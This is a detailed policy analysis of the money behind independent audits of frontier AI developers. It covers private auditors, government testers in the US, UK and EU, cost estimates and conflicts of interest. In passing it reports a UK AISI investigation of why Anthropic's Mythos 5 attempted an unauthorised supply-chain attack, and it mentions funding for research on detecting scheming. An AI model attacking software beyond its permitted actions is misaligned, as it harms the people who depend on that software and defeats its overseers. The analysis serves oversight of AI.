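The table lists donations, investments and industry grants. It leaves out fees and credits, because developers don't publish yearly totals for them.

| Recipient | Amount | Period | Status | Main sources | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $13.6 million | 2024 | Reported as income | Donors | Audits and research |
| METR | About $17 million of $38 million | Announced October 2024 | Pledge | Audacious Project | Tests of autonomous AI agents |
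| METR | About $71 million | Six months to August 2026 | Pledges | Donors; individual amounts not stated | Audits, incident investigations and research |
| AVERI | $7.5 million | By January 2026 | Raised | Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving and others | Audit standards, policy and pilots |
| Transluce | $11 million | One year, from about the end of 2025 | Target | Donors and earned revenue | Mostly research and tools; 15% for evaluations |
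| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Since October 2023 | Raised | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists | Safety research and evaluation methods |
| SecureBio | A share of over $5 million among 11 projects | December 2025 | Granted | AI Safety Fund | Tests of dangerous agent abilities |
| Apollo Research | A share of the same $5 million | December 2025 | Granted | AI Safety Fund | Research on detecting scheming |
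| Apollo Research | Undisclosed | January 2026 | Investment | 50Y and others | Monitoring products |
| Vals AI | $40 million | August 2026 | Investment | a16z and others | Benchmarks, mainly for businesses |
| Goodfire | Not included | – | Investment | Investors | Research and software for AI developers |
| FAR.AI | Over $30 million | 2025 | Pledges | Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others | Mostly general safety research and training |
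| FAR.AI, Apart Research and EvalEval | $763,000 in all | First half of 2026 | Granted | Founders Pledge | Manipulation tests and comparable results |

The rows do not add up to a meaningful total. The AI Safety Fund's grants appear both in its own row and in its grantees' rows, METR's three rows may overlap, and the periods range from six months to more than three years.

### What reaches audits each year

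The yearly estimate covers the pay of people who examine a named frontier developer using non-public information, and the cost of the compute they use. It excludes general research, tests of publicly available models, and products for other customers. It gives the rate of spending in late 2026, after the teams at Anthropic and OpenAI had started work.

METR affects the result most. About a quarter of its listed technical staff are on its team at Anthropic, and others review risk reports, test models before release and work on the OpenAI agreement. The low estimate therefore assumes that 40% of METR's money goes to audits, and the high estimate assumes 70%. The $71 million would let METR spend about $18 million a year over four years, or about $24 million a year over three.

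All figures in this table are our own calculations, in millions of dollars, at $470,000 per staff-year.

| Work | Low | High | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 7.1 | 16.6 | $71 million over four years × 40%; over three years × 70% |
| Apollo Research | 2.4 | 5.6 | 5 to 12 staff-years |
| Transluce | 0.8 | 3.3 | Half of the $11 million target × 15%; the full target × 30% |
| SecureBio | 0.9 | 3.8 | 2 to 8 staff-years |
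| AVERI | 0.4 | 2.0 | $7.5 million over two years × 10%; $13 million over two years × 30% |
| Accenture at Anthropic | 0.5 | 2.8 | 1 to 6 staff-years |
| Other evaluators and security firms | 0.9 | 4.7 | 2 to 10 staff-years |
| Compute credits | 1.0 | 5.2 | See below |
| Total | 14.0 | 44.0 | |

The low figure for credits covers the $400,000 that the Hugging Face investigators used, about $313,000 for Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI, and a small allowance for everyone else. The high figure is based on the theft of METR's key, which was harder to notice because METR itself used so many tokens.

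Own calculation for the high figure:

- The thieves' rate of use over a year: $600,000 ÷ 3 weeks × 52 = $10.4 million
- Auditors' own use, if it is half as high: $5.2 million

The number of people in the field gives a rough check on this estimate. If the 55 to 100 people who do technical work on frontier developers' safety spend half their time on audits, the staff cost of those audits is between $13 million and $24 million a year (own calculation: 27.5 to 50 staff-years × $470,000). The check isn't fully independent, because it uses the same cost per staff-year as the estimate. But it points to the lower part of the range, so the middle figure is $25 million rather than the midpoint of $29 million.

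The assumed shares of time are the weakest part of the estimate. No auditor publishes a budget that separates audits from research, and the two overlap. For example, a METR researcher may design a harder test and later use it to examine a developer. Counting all of METR's spending would add about $11 million to the low total and $7 million to the high one (own calculation: $17.8 million − $7.1 million; $23.7 million − $16.6 million).

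Even so, private funding for audits has grown. METR spent $8.2 million in total in 2024. If 40% to 70% of that went to audits, it spent $3.3 million to $5.8 million on them, and its audit spending has since roughly doubled or tripled (own calculation: $7.1 million ÷ $3.3 million; $16.6 million ÷ $5.8 million).

Donors have paid for most of this growth. METR, Transluce, SecureBio and AVERI, which all rely heavily on donations, account for about 66% of the low total and 58% of the high one (own calculation: $9.2 million ÷ $14 million; $25.7 million ÷ $44 million). METR alone accounts for 38% to 51%. At the spending rates assumed here, the money pledged to METR will run out in about 2029 or 2030, or sooner if it hires faster.

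## Government funding

The British government spends about £66 million ($88 million) a year on UK AISI, more than three times the $25 million or so that private funders put into audits of frontier developers. The United States, where most of those developers are headquartered, gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026. Both bodies also do research and advise the rest of government, so only part of each sum pays for testing. The European Union spends less on outside testing but has the strongest legal powers.

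| Body | Annual budget | Staff | Compute | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | $10 million in fiscal 2026, plus about $5 million from a loan | About 30 (own estimate) | No separate figure | Four published model reports a year planned at current funding |
| UK AISI | £66 million (about $88 million) | More than 100 technical staff | Priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion | More than 30 models tested by December 2025 |
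| AI Office (EU) | No separate figure for testing; a tender of about €9 million for outside help | More than 125 in 2025, in all roles | No separate figure | Powers to demand documents and test models |

The dollar figures in this section assume $1.33 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro.

### CAISI's budget

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. By November 2026 the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but most of the budget documents use the old name.

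The congressional text for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), which Federal Budget IQ quotes, reserved at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and up to $10 million for CAISI. CAISI had received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. The difference is a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal computer systems.

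Own calculation from IFP's figures:

- Loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026: $10 million ÷ 2 = $5 million a year
- Appropriation plus loan: $10 million + $5 million = $15 million

Both figures are right because Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million and the loan let it spend more. The loan was for only two years, so CAISI's budget will shrink in fiscal 2027 unless Congress provides new money.

For fiscal 2027, the president asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI, which NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* divides into an $11 million base and a $16 million increase. A June presentation by NIST officials, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), gives the total as $28 million, apparently because it counts the whole $17 million increase in NIST's AI budget as CAISI's. About $1 million of that increase is an inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work, according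 to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year for it for fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The authorisation would only permit the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. FedScoop reports that he proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it because he thought nobody could yet know what CAISI would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment.

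None of these proposals had visibly changed CAISI's funding by early November, more than a month into fiscal 2027. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, still gave CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year. Any increase also has to compete with other science for money, and the House's draft budget would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $725 million, according to Gates and Szakal.

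### What the extra $16 million would buy

NIST would use the increase to create 34 posts, including five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive hacking. It expects to fill them gradually, so in the first year they would provide only 25 staff-years of work.

Own calculation from NIST's request:

- Salaries and benefits in the first year: $3.71 million + $1.37 million = $5.08 million, or 32% of the increase
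- Full increase per staff-year in the first year: $16.05 million ÷ 25 = about $642,000
- Full increase per post, once all are filled: $16.05 million ÷ 34 = about $472,000

The last figure is almost the same as the $470,000 these calculations use for a staff-year at a non-profit auditor, but NIST pays lower salaries and spends more of the money on contractors, equipment and research agreements.

With the increase, NIST expects CAISI to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027, rising to 12 a year by 2029. Without it, NIST expects four, rising to five.

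Own calculation:

- Cost per extra report in 2027: $16.05 million ÷ (8 − 4) = about $4 million
- Cost per extra report from 2029: $16.05 million ÷ (12 − 5) = about $2.3 million

These amounts would pay for two to four AAL-2 audits at the price Brundage and colleagues estimated. The comparison is partly unfair to CAISI, because its staff also develop tests, study foreign models and advise other agencies, and may write unpublished reports. However, the only measure of output that NIST gave Congress for this money was the number of published reports.

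Even that measure has become unreliable, because in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In August, members of Congress began asking why. But NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the halt may not have covered foreign models.

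### The $84 million estimate

IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to carry out all its duties under the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. IFP grouped these duties into four tasks, estimated the staff needed for each, and added support staff, overheads, contracts and compute. It also consulted people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its staffing estimates with the staffing of bodies such as UK AISI.

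IFP estimates that the four tasks would cost $52 million. It assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year and adds 10% for other overheads. It then adds 10% of that total for contracts and grants, and 8% for compute. Working backwards from $84 million with those percentages gives the rest of the budget.

Own calculation:

- Staff costs: $84 million ÷ (1.10 × 1.18) = $64.7 million
- Support staff: $64.7 million − $52 million = $12.7 million
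- Total staff: $64.7 million ÷ $350,000 = about 185 people

| Item | Millions of dollars | Staff at $350,000 each (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | 24.6 | 70 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | 13.7 | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | 10.2 | 29 |
| Leadership and support staff (own calculation) | 12.7 | 36 |
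| Other overheads (own calculation) | 6.5 | – |
| Contracts and grants (own calculation) | 7.1 | – |
| Compute (own calculation) | 5.7 | – |
| Total | 84.0 | About 185 |

The reconstruction doesn't fit perfectly, because IFP says it allowed one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, but the table has one for every four. IFP's ratio would give a total of $74 million to $79 million, so the full estimate may include some leadership posts outside that ratio.

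Staff account for 77% of the total, so the most important assumptions are the number of people and the cost of each. IFP took the $195,200 salary at the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington and multiplied it by 1.8, the ratio of NIST's internal running costs to its salaries. It used the result for all staff, which it acknowledges overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. At $470,000 each, the same 185 people would cost $87 million, and contracts and compute would bring the total to about $103 million (own calculation: 185 × $470,000 × 1.18).

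IFP also assumes that CAISI's tests can run for many years before they need major updates, so CAISI could hire most of its engineers early, build the evaluations and then move the engineers to other work. But stronger models have quickly outgrown METR's tasks. If CAISI's tests become outdated as quickly, the $24.6 million for developing them will be an ongoing cost.

The $5.7 million compute budget also looks small. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 of compute, so the whole budget would pay for 14 investigations of that size. For a six-person team inside a developer, compute would cost about 60% as much as staff, based on earlier calculations. At that rate, the 39 people running CAISI's evaluations would need about $8.2 million of compute (own calculation: $13.7 million in staff costs × 60%). Developers may provide some of this compute for free, as they do for METR.

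UK AISI gave a reason to spend more on testing in July 2026, when it warned that cheap tests can understate how dangerous a model is in cyberattacks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A model that fails to break into a system with $100 of compute may succeed with $10,000, so a tester with a small budget could wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

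Much of the $84 million is for work that has little to do with auditing, such as international standards and industry liaison. The two tasks that involve developing and running evaluations make up 74% of the $52 million. The same share of the whole budget would be about $62 million (own calculation: $38.3 million ÷ $52 million × $84 million). Even within those tasks, some staff would study Chinese models or the spread of AI abroad.

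IFP also describes a limited CAISI, costing $26 million a year, that would run basic evaluations on new American and foreign models but have little capacity to work with industry or the intelligence agencies. By the same method, this budget would support about 57 staff (own calculation: $26 million ÷ 1.298 ÷ $350,000). The president requested a similar amount, $27 million. IFP points out that officials prepared the request before the appearance of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which are much more capable of carrying out cyberattacks than earlier models.

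The estimate built up from tasks is better evidence than IFP's calculation that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match UK AISI's share of the UK government budget. That comparison is unconvincing because the work depends on how many developers and models there are to test, and a country with a larger government doesn't necessarily have more of either.

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), gives a higher estimate. It proposes an enlarged CAISI that would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The plan includes dedicated high-security computing facilities, which the 8% that IFP allots to compute could not cover.

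Own calculation, spreading the set-up cost over five years:

- Low: $67 million + ($155 million ÷ 5) = $98 million a year
- High: $155 million + ($275 million ÷ 5) = $210 million a year

Much of the gap between the two estimates therefore comes from a choice about where to test models. CAISI can do without most of the secure facilities if its staff test models on developers' own machines. It would need those facilities to hold a model's weights itself or to combine tests with military secrets.

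### UK AISI's budget and output

UK AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and long-term resource commitments. It also has policy and operations staff, some of whom have worked in the prime minister's office or national security.

Comparisons of the two institutes' funding depend on the American figure used. Transformer wrote that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, which matches the $15 million figure that includes the loan (own calculation: $88 million ÷ $15 million = 5.9). The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which is closer to the $10 million appropriation alone. Transformer also reported that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, which suggests that CAISI has about 30 people.

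Own calculation for UK AISI: £66 million ÷ 100 technical staff = £660,000, or about $880,000 each

This is nearly twice the working figure for a staff-year, because the budget also supports policy staff, research and grants. UK AISI reported that one programme, the Alignment Project, had funded 60 research projects by February 2026 and that its total funding had reached £27 million. That is an average of £450,000 per project (own calculation), though partners outside the institute provided some of the money. These grants may lead to better methods, but they don't pay anyone to examine a developer.

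UK AISI has access to far more computing power than any private auditor. It has priority on national research computers worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other users. It can use them to run open-weight models, train small models for experiments and process large volumes of results. It cannot run a closed model such as Claude or GPT there unless the developer provides the weights, so it still depends on the developer's own computers for the most important tests.

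UK AISI says that by December 2025 it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models in about two years. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute found major safety gaps in every leading model, including Claude and Gemini, and got AI systems to explain how to make chemical and biological weapons. Developers use the institute's findings. Transformer reported that OpenAI's published safety information for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have reported problems privately.

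The institute also publishes research that other auditors can use. In October 2026 it tested whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from a published description, which would defeat efforts to restrict access to those tools. The same month, UK AISI published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised supply-chain attack (an attack on software that others rely on) in an incident at the institute. A well-funded public tester evidently has the same trouble containing powerful models as private firms such as Irregular.

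### The European Union

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. In 2025 the Commission said the office employed more than 125 people, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technical staff. Many of them promote AI or coordinate policy, so far fewer of them could test a frontier model.

The office buys some of its expertise. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for six contracts, worth about €9 million in total, for technical help with AI safety. The contracts covered biological and other weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, wider social risks and software for testing agents.

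Own calculation, if the contracts last three years:

- €9 million ÷ 3 = €3 million a year, or about $3.5 million
- $3.5 million ÷ $470,000 = about 7 staff-years a year

Seven people could not cover six subjects in depth at every developer. Philanthropy provides a little of the missing capacity. For example, Founders Pledge granted FAR.AI $500,000 for manipulation tests that the office can use.

In June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise the office. Under the AI Act, the panel can formally alert the office when it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. Its members have other jobs. If each gave one day a month, the panel would contribute about three staff-years a year (own calculation: 60 × 12 days ÷ 260 working days). It can help the office decide which models to examine and whether a test is sound, but the office's staff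 and contractors would still do most of the work.

### How much public money reaches audits

No government publishes how much it spends on audits as defined for the private total. A rough estimate for the two largest testing bodies assumes that their staff spend between a quarter and half of their time on these audits.

Own calculation:

- UK AISI: 100 technical staff × 25% to 50% = 25 to 50 staff-years
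- CAISI: 30 staff × 25% to 50% = 7.5 to 15 staff-years
- Total: 32.5 to 65 staff-years, worth $15 million to $31 million at $470,000 each

The comparable estimate for private auditors was 27.5 to 50 staff-years, so governments and private organisations probably do similar amounts of this work. The UK does about three-quarters of the government work. Halving UK AISI's budget would remove more public auditing capacity than CAISI now has.

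### Secrets and legal powers

To judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or chemical weapon, a tester may need to compare its answers with classified information, which private auditors cannot legally obtain without the government's help. IFP expects CAISI to develop such tests with the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, and the Department of Homeland Security. The Star reports that UK AISI recruits from the British intelligence agencies and works with them to identify threats.

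According to NIST, CAISI's official role is to lead unclassified evaluations and coordinate with the defence and intelligence agencies. It can use these agencies' secret information only if they cooperate, and it has few staff to spare for working with them.

Governments can also compel a developer to cooperate, which METR and Apollo Research cannot do. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, require access to the source code, and test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

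CAISI and UK AISI rely on voluntary agreements. Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or at the developers has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. In 2026 the US government showed that it can stop a release when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But CAISI played only a minor part in those decisions. It seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the model went offline, and the results apparently had little influence.

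Like CAISI, UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers, but it has more influence inside government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director was previously the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre. These connections cost almost nothing, and a larger budget alone would not give CAISI the same influence.

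### Pay, politics and slow hiring

The two senior hacking specialists that NIST wants to hire would earn $143,913 and $169,279. METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000, about three times the higher NIST salary. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that the people CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reports. He wants to attract them for "tours of duty", short periods of public service before they return to industry.

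Short stays in government could bring in people who would never make a career there, but those people take their knowledge of each developer's systems with them when they leave. Some may return to the companies they have just tested. IFP suggests hiring senior researchers on special federal pay scales that allow salaries above the normal limit. It also proposes borrowing staff from other institutions as a stopgap.

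Money also reaches public bodies slowly, whereas a private auditor can start hiring as soon as a donor pays. The fiscal 2027 request went to Congress in April 2026, for spending that could begin in October at the earliest. NIST assumes that its new posts will be vacant for a quarter of the first year on average. On that schedule, a person hired for one of the requested posts would do little useful work before 2027, by which time developers would have released several new models.

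There are quicker ways to fund CAISI. According to IFP, NIST's leaders have discretion over about 70% of its main research account, which holds around $1.1 billion, and the Commerce Department has a separate fund for one-off investments. The difference between the president's request and IFP's estimate is $57 million. Moving that amount to CAISI would take about 7% of the flexible money (own calculation: $57 million ÷ ($1.1 billion × 70%)). Other NIST programmes would lose that money while the administration is also proposing to cut them.

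Political interference has probably damaged CAISI more than low pay has. Transformer reported that in April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because the administration was hostile to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

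Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. ABC News reported that critics fear officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Both could happen, but suppression would be more serious for an auditor, because outsiders rely on its reports to learn what the developer would not tell them.

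A private auditor can lose its donors or its access, but no single official can dismiss its director and stop its publications. This is a reason to fund private auditors as well as government ones, even where a government could do all the work itself.

### When public bodies should do the auditing

Other industries have long divided audits between governments and private firms. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine such systems, mostly American, that cover civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

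Audit systems differ in how much public bodies take part in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors.

Public involvement was greater where information was sensitive, a company's claims were costly to check, the risks were highly uncertain, or third parties could be severely harmed. Markets with only a few large companies also tended to have more public auditing. Where the stakes are lower, efficiency matters more, and the work can go to whoever already has the staff, expertise and access.

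Frontier AI meets all of these conditions. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies participate directly in the most safety-critical model evaluations, especially those with gray-box or white-box access. They would leave governance audits, security audits and most black-box evaluations to private firms under public supervision. If the number of developers and models grows, governments will need more help from private auditors.

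They conclude that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US might need much larger resources than CAISI's, with hundreds of employees, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. At IFP's figure of $350,000 per employee, 200 people would cost $70 million a year and 300 would cost $105 million (own calculation), excluding any extra compute. That range includes both IFP's estimate and the $100 million that Obernolte suggested. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because "hundreds" could also mean 800 employees.

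The study acknowledges its limits. It recorded how industries divide the work but did not measure which arrangement finds more problems, so a common practice could still be a poor one. It describes its staffing figures as rough first approximations. It also scaled capacity partly by industry size, although a developer's revenue can double without doubling the number of models that need testing.

Practice in the United States is close to the reverse of the study's recommendation. Two private organisations, METR at Anthropic and Apollo Research at OpenAI, have deeper access than CAISI had when it tested ChatGPT Agent. Following the recommendation would mean giving CAISI deeper access as well as more staff, but developers may hesitate to open their records to a body whose staff now answer informally to the White House.

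## Who should pay, and how payment affects independence

Money for audits can come from the audited company, donors, a fund shared by the industry, a compulsory levy or fee, insurers and large customers, or taxpayers. Each arrangement gives somebody a chance to influence the result. The danger is greatest when the payer also chooses the auditor and stands to lose from a bad report.

| Source of money | Route to the auditor | Who chooses the auditor | Where influence can enter |
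|---|---|---|---|
| Audited company | A fee, compute credits or both | The company | The company can replace a strict auditor |
| Donors | Grants to the auditor | The auditor and the developer, by agreement | Donors may own shares in the developer, which still controls access |
| Pooled industry fund | Voluntary contributions to a fund, which pays the auditor | The fund | Contributors can put pressure on the fund's managers or stop paying |
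| Compulsory levy or user fee | Payments to a regulator, which does the audit or hires an auditor | The regulator | Companies can lobby over the fee and the deadlines |
| Insurers and large customers | Part of an insurance premium or purchase price | The insurer or customer | The payer cares mainly about its own losses |
| Taxpayers | A government budget | A government agency | Politicians can cut the budget or suppress results |

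### What developers give their auditors now

METR took no fee from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, CNBC reports, though the investigators used OpenAI's credits. OpenAI's four embedded assessors may not all have the same financial terms. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment for the six-week project, but OpenAI will cover the compute and provide devices and a temporary workspace. METR usually refuses fees, so it should be taking none for its embedded assessment either. Apollo Research and Goodfire may be taking fees, since OpenAI offers payment to all its outside assessors.

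Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly, also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to large firms as part of a separate business relationship. NPR found that neither company's press release about the evaluation addressed the possible conflict of interest.

In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) states that an embedded evaluator should not belong to a frontier developer, do other significant business with it, or accept payment that depends on the findings. These conditions would allow a fixed fee, but Accenture's other work for Anthropic would breach them if that work is significant.

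### The case against payment by the audited company

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into packages and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes how a bank could go to a more compliant agency if an analyst thought a package did not deserve the top grade of AAA. An agency that refused to lower its standards lost business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings were years away and too small to threaten its survival. The agencies had government certification, but that alone did not protect their ratings from this pressure.

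Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after concealing its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron on top of its audit fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. The consulting fees gave Andersen a second reason to keep Enron happy. For the same reason, Accenture's other business with Anthropic matters even if Accenture's evaluation fee is fixed.

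Andersen's customers abandoned it after the scandal, so its lenience was very costly in the end. But Scholl argues that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000.

Suppose an auditor earns $3 million a year from a developer, keeps a fifth of it as profit, and would lose the client for five years if it wrote a harsh report.

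Own calculation:

- Profit at risk from a harsh report: $3 million × 20% × 5 years = $3 million
- Expected fine for a lenient report, if the fine is $745,000 and the chance of discovery is 50%: about $373,000
- Fine that would match the profit at risk: $3 million ÷ 50% = $6 million

Lenience could also damage the auditor's reputation, but the damage may come long after the people who wrote the report have left.

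Auditors of frontier AI have very few possible clients, which makes it harder to stay independent of those who pay them. An auditor paid equally by five developers would lose 20% of its income if one left, whereas an accounting firm paid equally by 1,000 clients would lose 0.1% (own calculation). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an evaluator's independence depends partly on whether its business would dry up after an unfavourable report.

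### Whether disclosure, rotation and oversight are enough

Supporters of developer-paid audits usually argue that companies already pay for their own financial audits and that rules limit the conflict of interest. After Enron, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit. It also required senior audit partners to rotate and created a board to inspect audit firms. Brundage and colleagues propose similar protections for AI audits: compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods.

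Having the audited company pay also has practical advantages, because the money comes from the business that creates the risk and the amount can grow with the work. Illinois has chosen this approach. From January 2028, its law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. A developer covered by the law cannot simply stop buying audits, but it still commissions them itself.

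Disclosure works only if the rules cover the relevant conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard includes a checklist question on whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that this misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He writes that one evaluator in METR's November study of Anthropic was discussing a job there, yet the recorded answer to the question was "No". The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

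He also found that AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling its own evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling that evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them, but would not prohibit the work because of the investment alone. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. These gaps would be fairly easy to close by copying the rules of medical journals.

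Rotating auditors is harder in a field this small. If every developer had to change its lead auditor every three years, METR, Apollo Research and a few others would mostly exchange clients, and each new team would spend months learning unfamiliar systems. Rotating individual team members would preserve more of that knowledge, but the auditing organisation would still depend on the client. Overseeing auditors requires a body that can reopen audits and penalise auditors for bad ones. Brundage and colleagues have proposed such a body, but it does not exist yet.

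An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who pays auditors can make them more truthful. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied factories that hired private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other teams repeat some measurements. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories then polluted less.

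The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. A second team can also repeat a pollution reading more easily than a judgement about whether a model is deceptive. The experiment is still better evidence than an analogy with Enron, because the researchers could compare factories under both systems.

### Influence without a fee

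An auditor that refuses a developer's money still needs access to the developer's next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may therefore feel pressure to avoid findings that could endanger future access. METR has acknowledged that its work with non-public models and the free compute it receives both give it this incentive.

A developer's credits are easier to replace than the access it grants. A donor or public fund could have paid the normal price for the Hugging Face investigators' tokens, which would have cost another $400,000, but OpenAI would still have decided which records they saw. Buying compute from a third party would also protect an investigation from losing the developer's credits halfway through.

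Contracts can give a developer influence over an audit even when it pays the auditor nothing. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) stated that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the published post because METR had received sensitive information. A legal check for trade secrets is understandable, but a communications team also looks after the company's image. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI approve the staff who will work on site and screen them for conflicts of interest, so the audited company helps judge its auditor's independence.

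A job offer from a developer can be worth more to an auditor than any fee. An auditor who expects to join a developer may avoid offending its managers, even if the auditor's employer is funded entirely by donations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A one-year ban on joining the audited company would reduce the temptation but make auditing a less attractive career, unless employers compensated auditors for the restriction.

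### Donors who own Anthropic shares

METR refuses fees, so it depends on donors, and critics have examined how those donors got their money. The most aggressive criticism came from Bass (2026), who claimed in a September post on X that Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, held Anthropic shares worth more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier. He argued that METR cannot risk harming Anthropic because Good Ventures finances most of the organisations around METR, including some that fund it.

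The accusation depends on how large the holding is, whether the money reaches METR, and whether it affects METR's findings. If Bass's figure for the holding is right, the foundation has a lot of money at stake.

Own calculation: $7.7 billion × 1% = $77 million

A 1% fall in the share price would therefore cost Good Ventures more than the $71 million that all METR's donors pledged in six months. The foundation cannot pay this wealth to Moskovitz as profit, but the value of the shares determines how much it can give away.

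AVERI and FAR.AI both receive grants from Coefficient Giving, which distributes much of Good Ventures' money. METR's link to Good Ventures is less direct and harder to trace. Some of its supporters are pooled funds, which pass on money from many people, and METR doesn't publish how much each supporter gives, so outsiders cannot calculate how much it depends indirectly on any one fortune.

METR has responded to doubts about its funding by saying that it takes no money from AI companies or their employees and controls its own research methods, NPR reports. It also has a new conflict-of-interest policy, under which it weighs the skills a project needs against possible bias. This does not settle Bass's charge, because METR's funding rule does not cover foundations that own shares in AI companies.

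METR's harsh October review of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence that METR doesn't simply favour the company. But a critical report isn't always bad for a developer's share price. METR's November finding that AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research worried many people, but it may also have appealed to investors just before the company's flotation.

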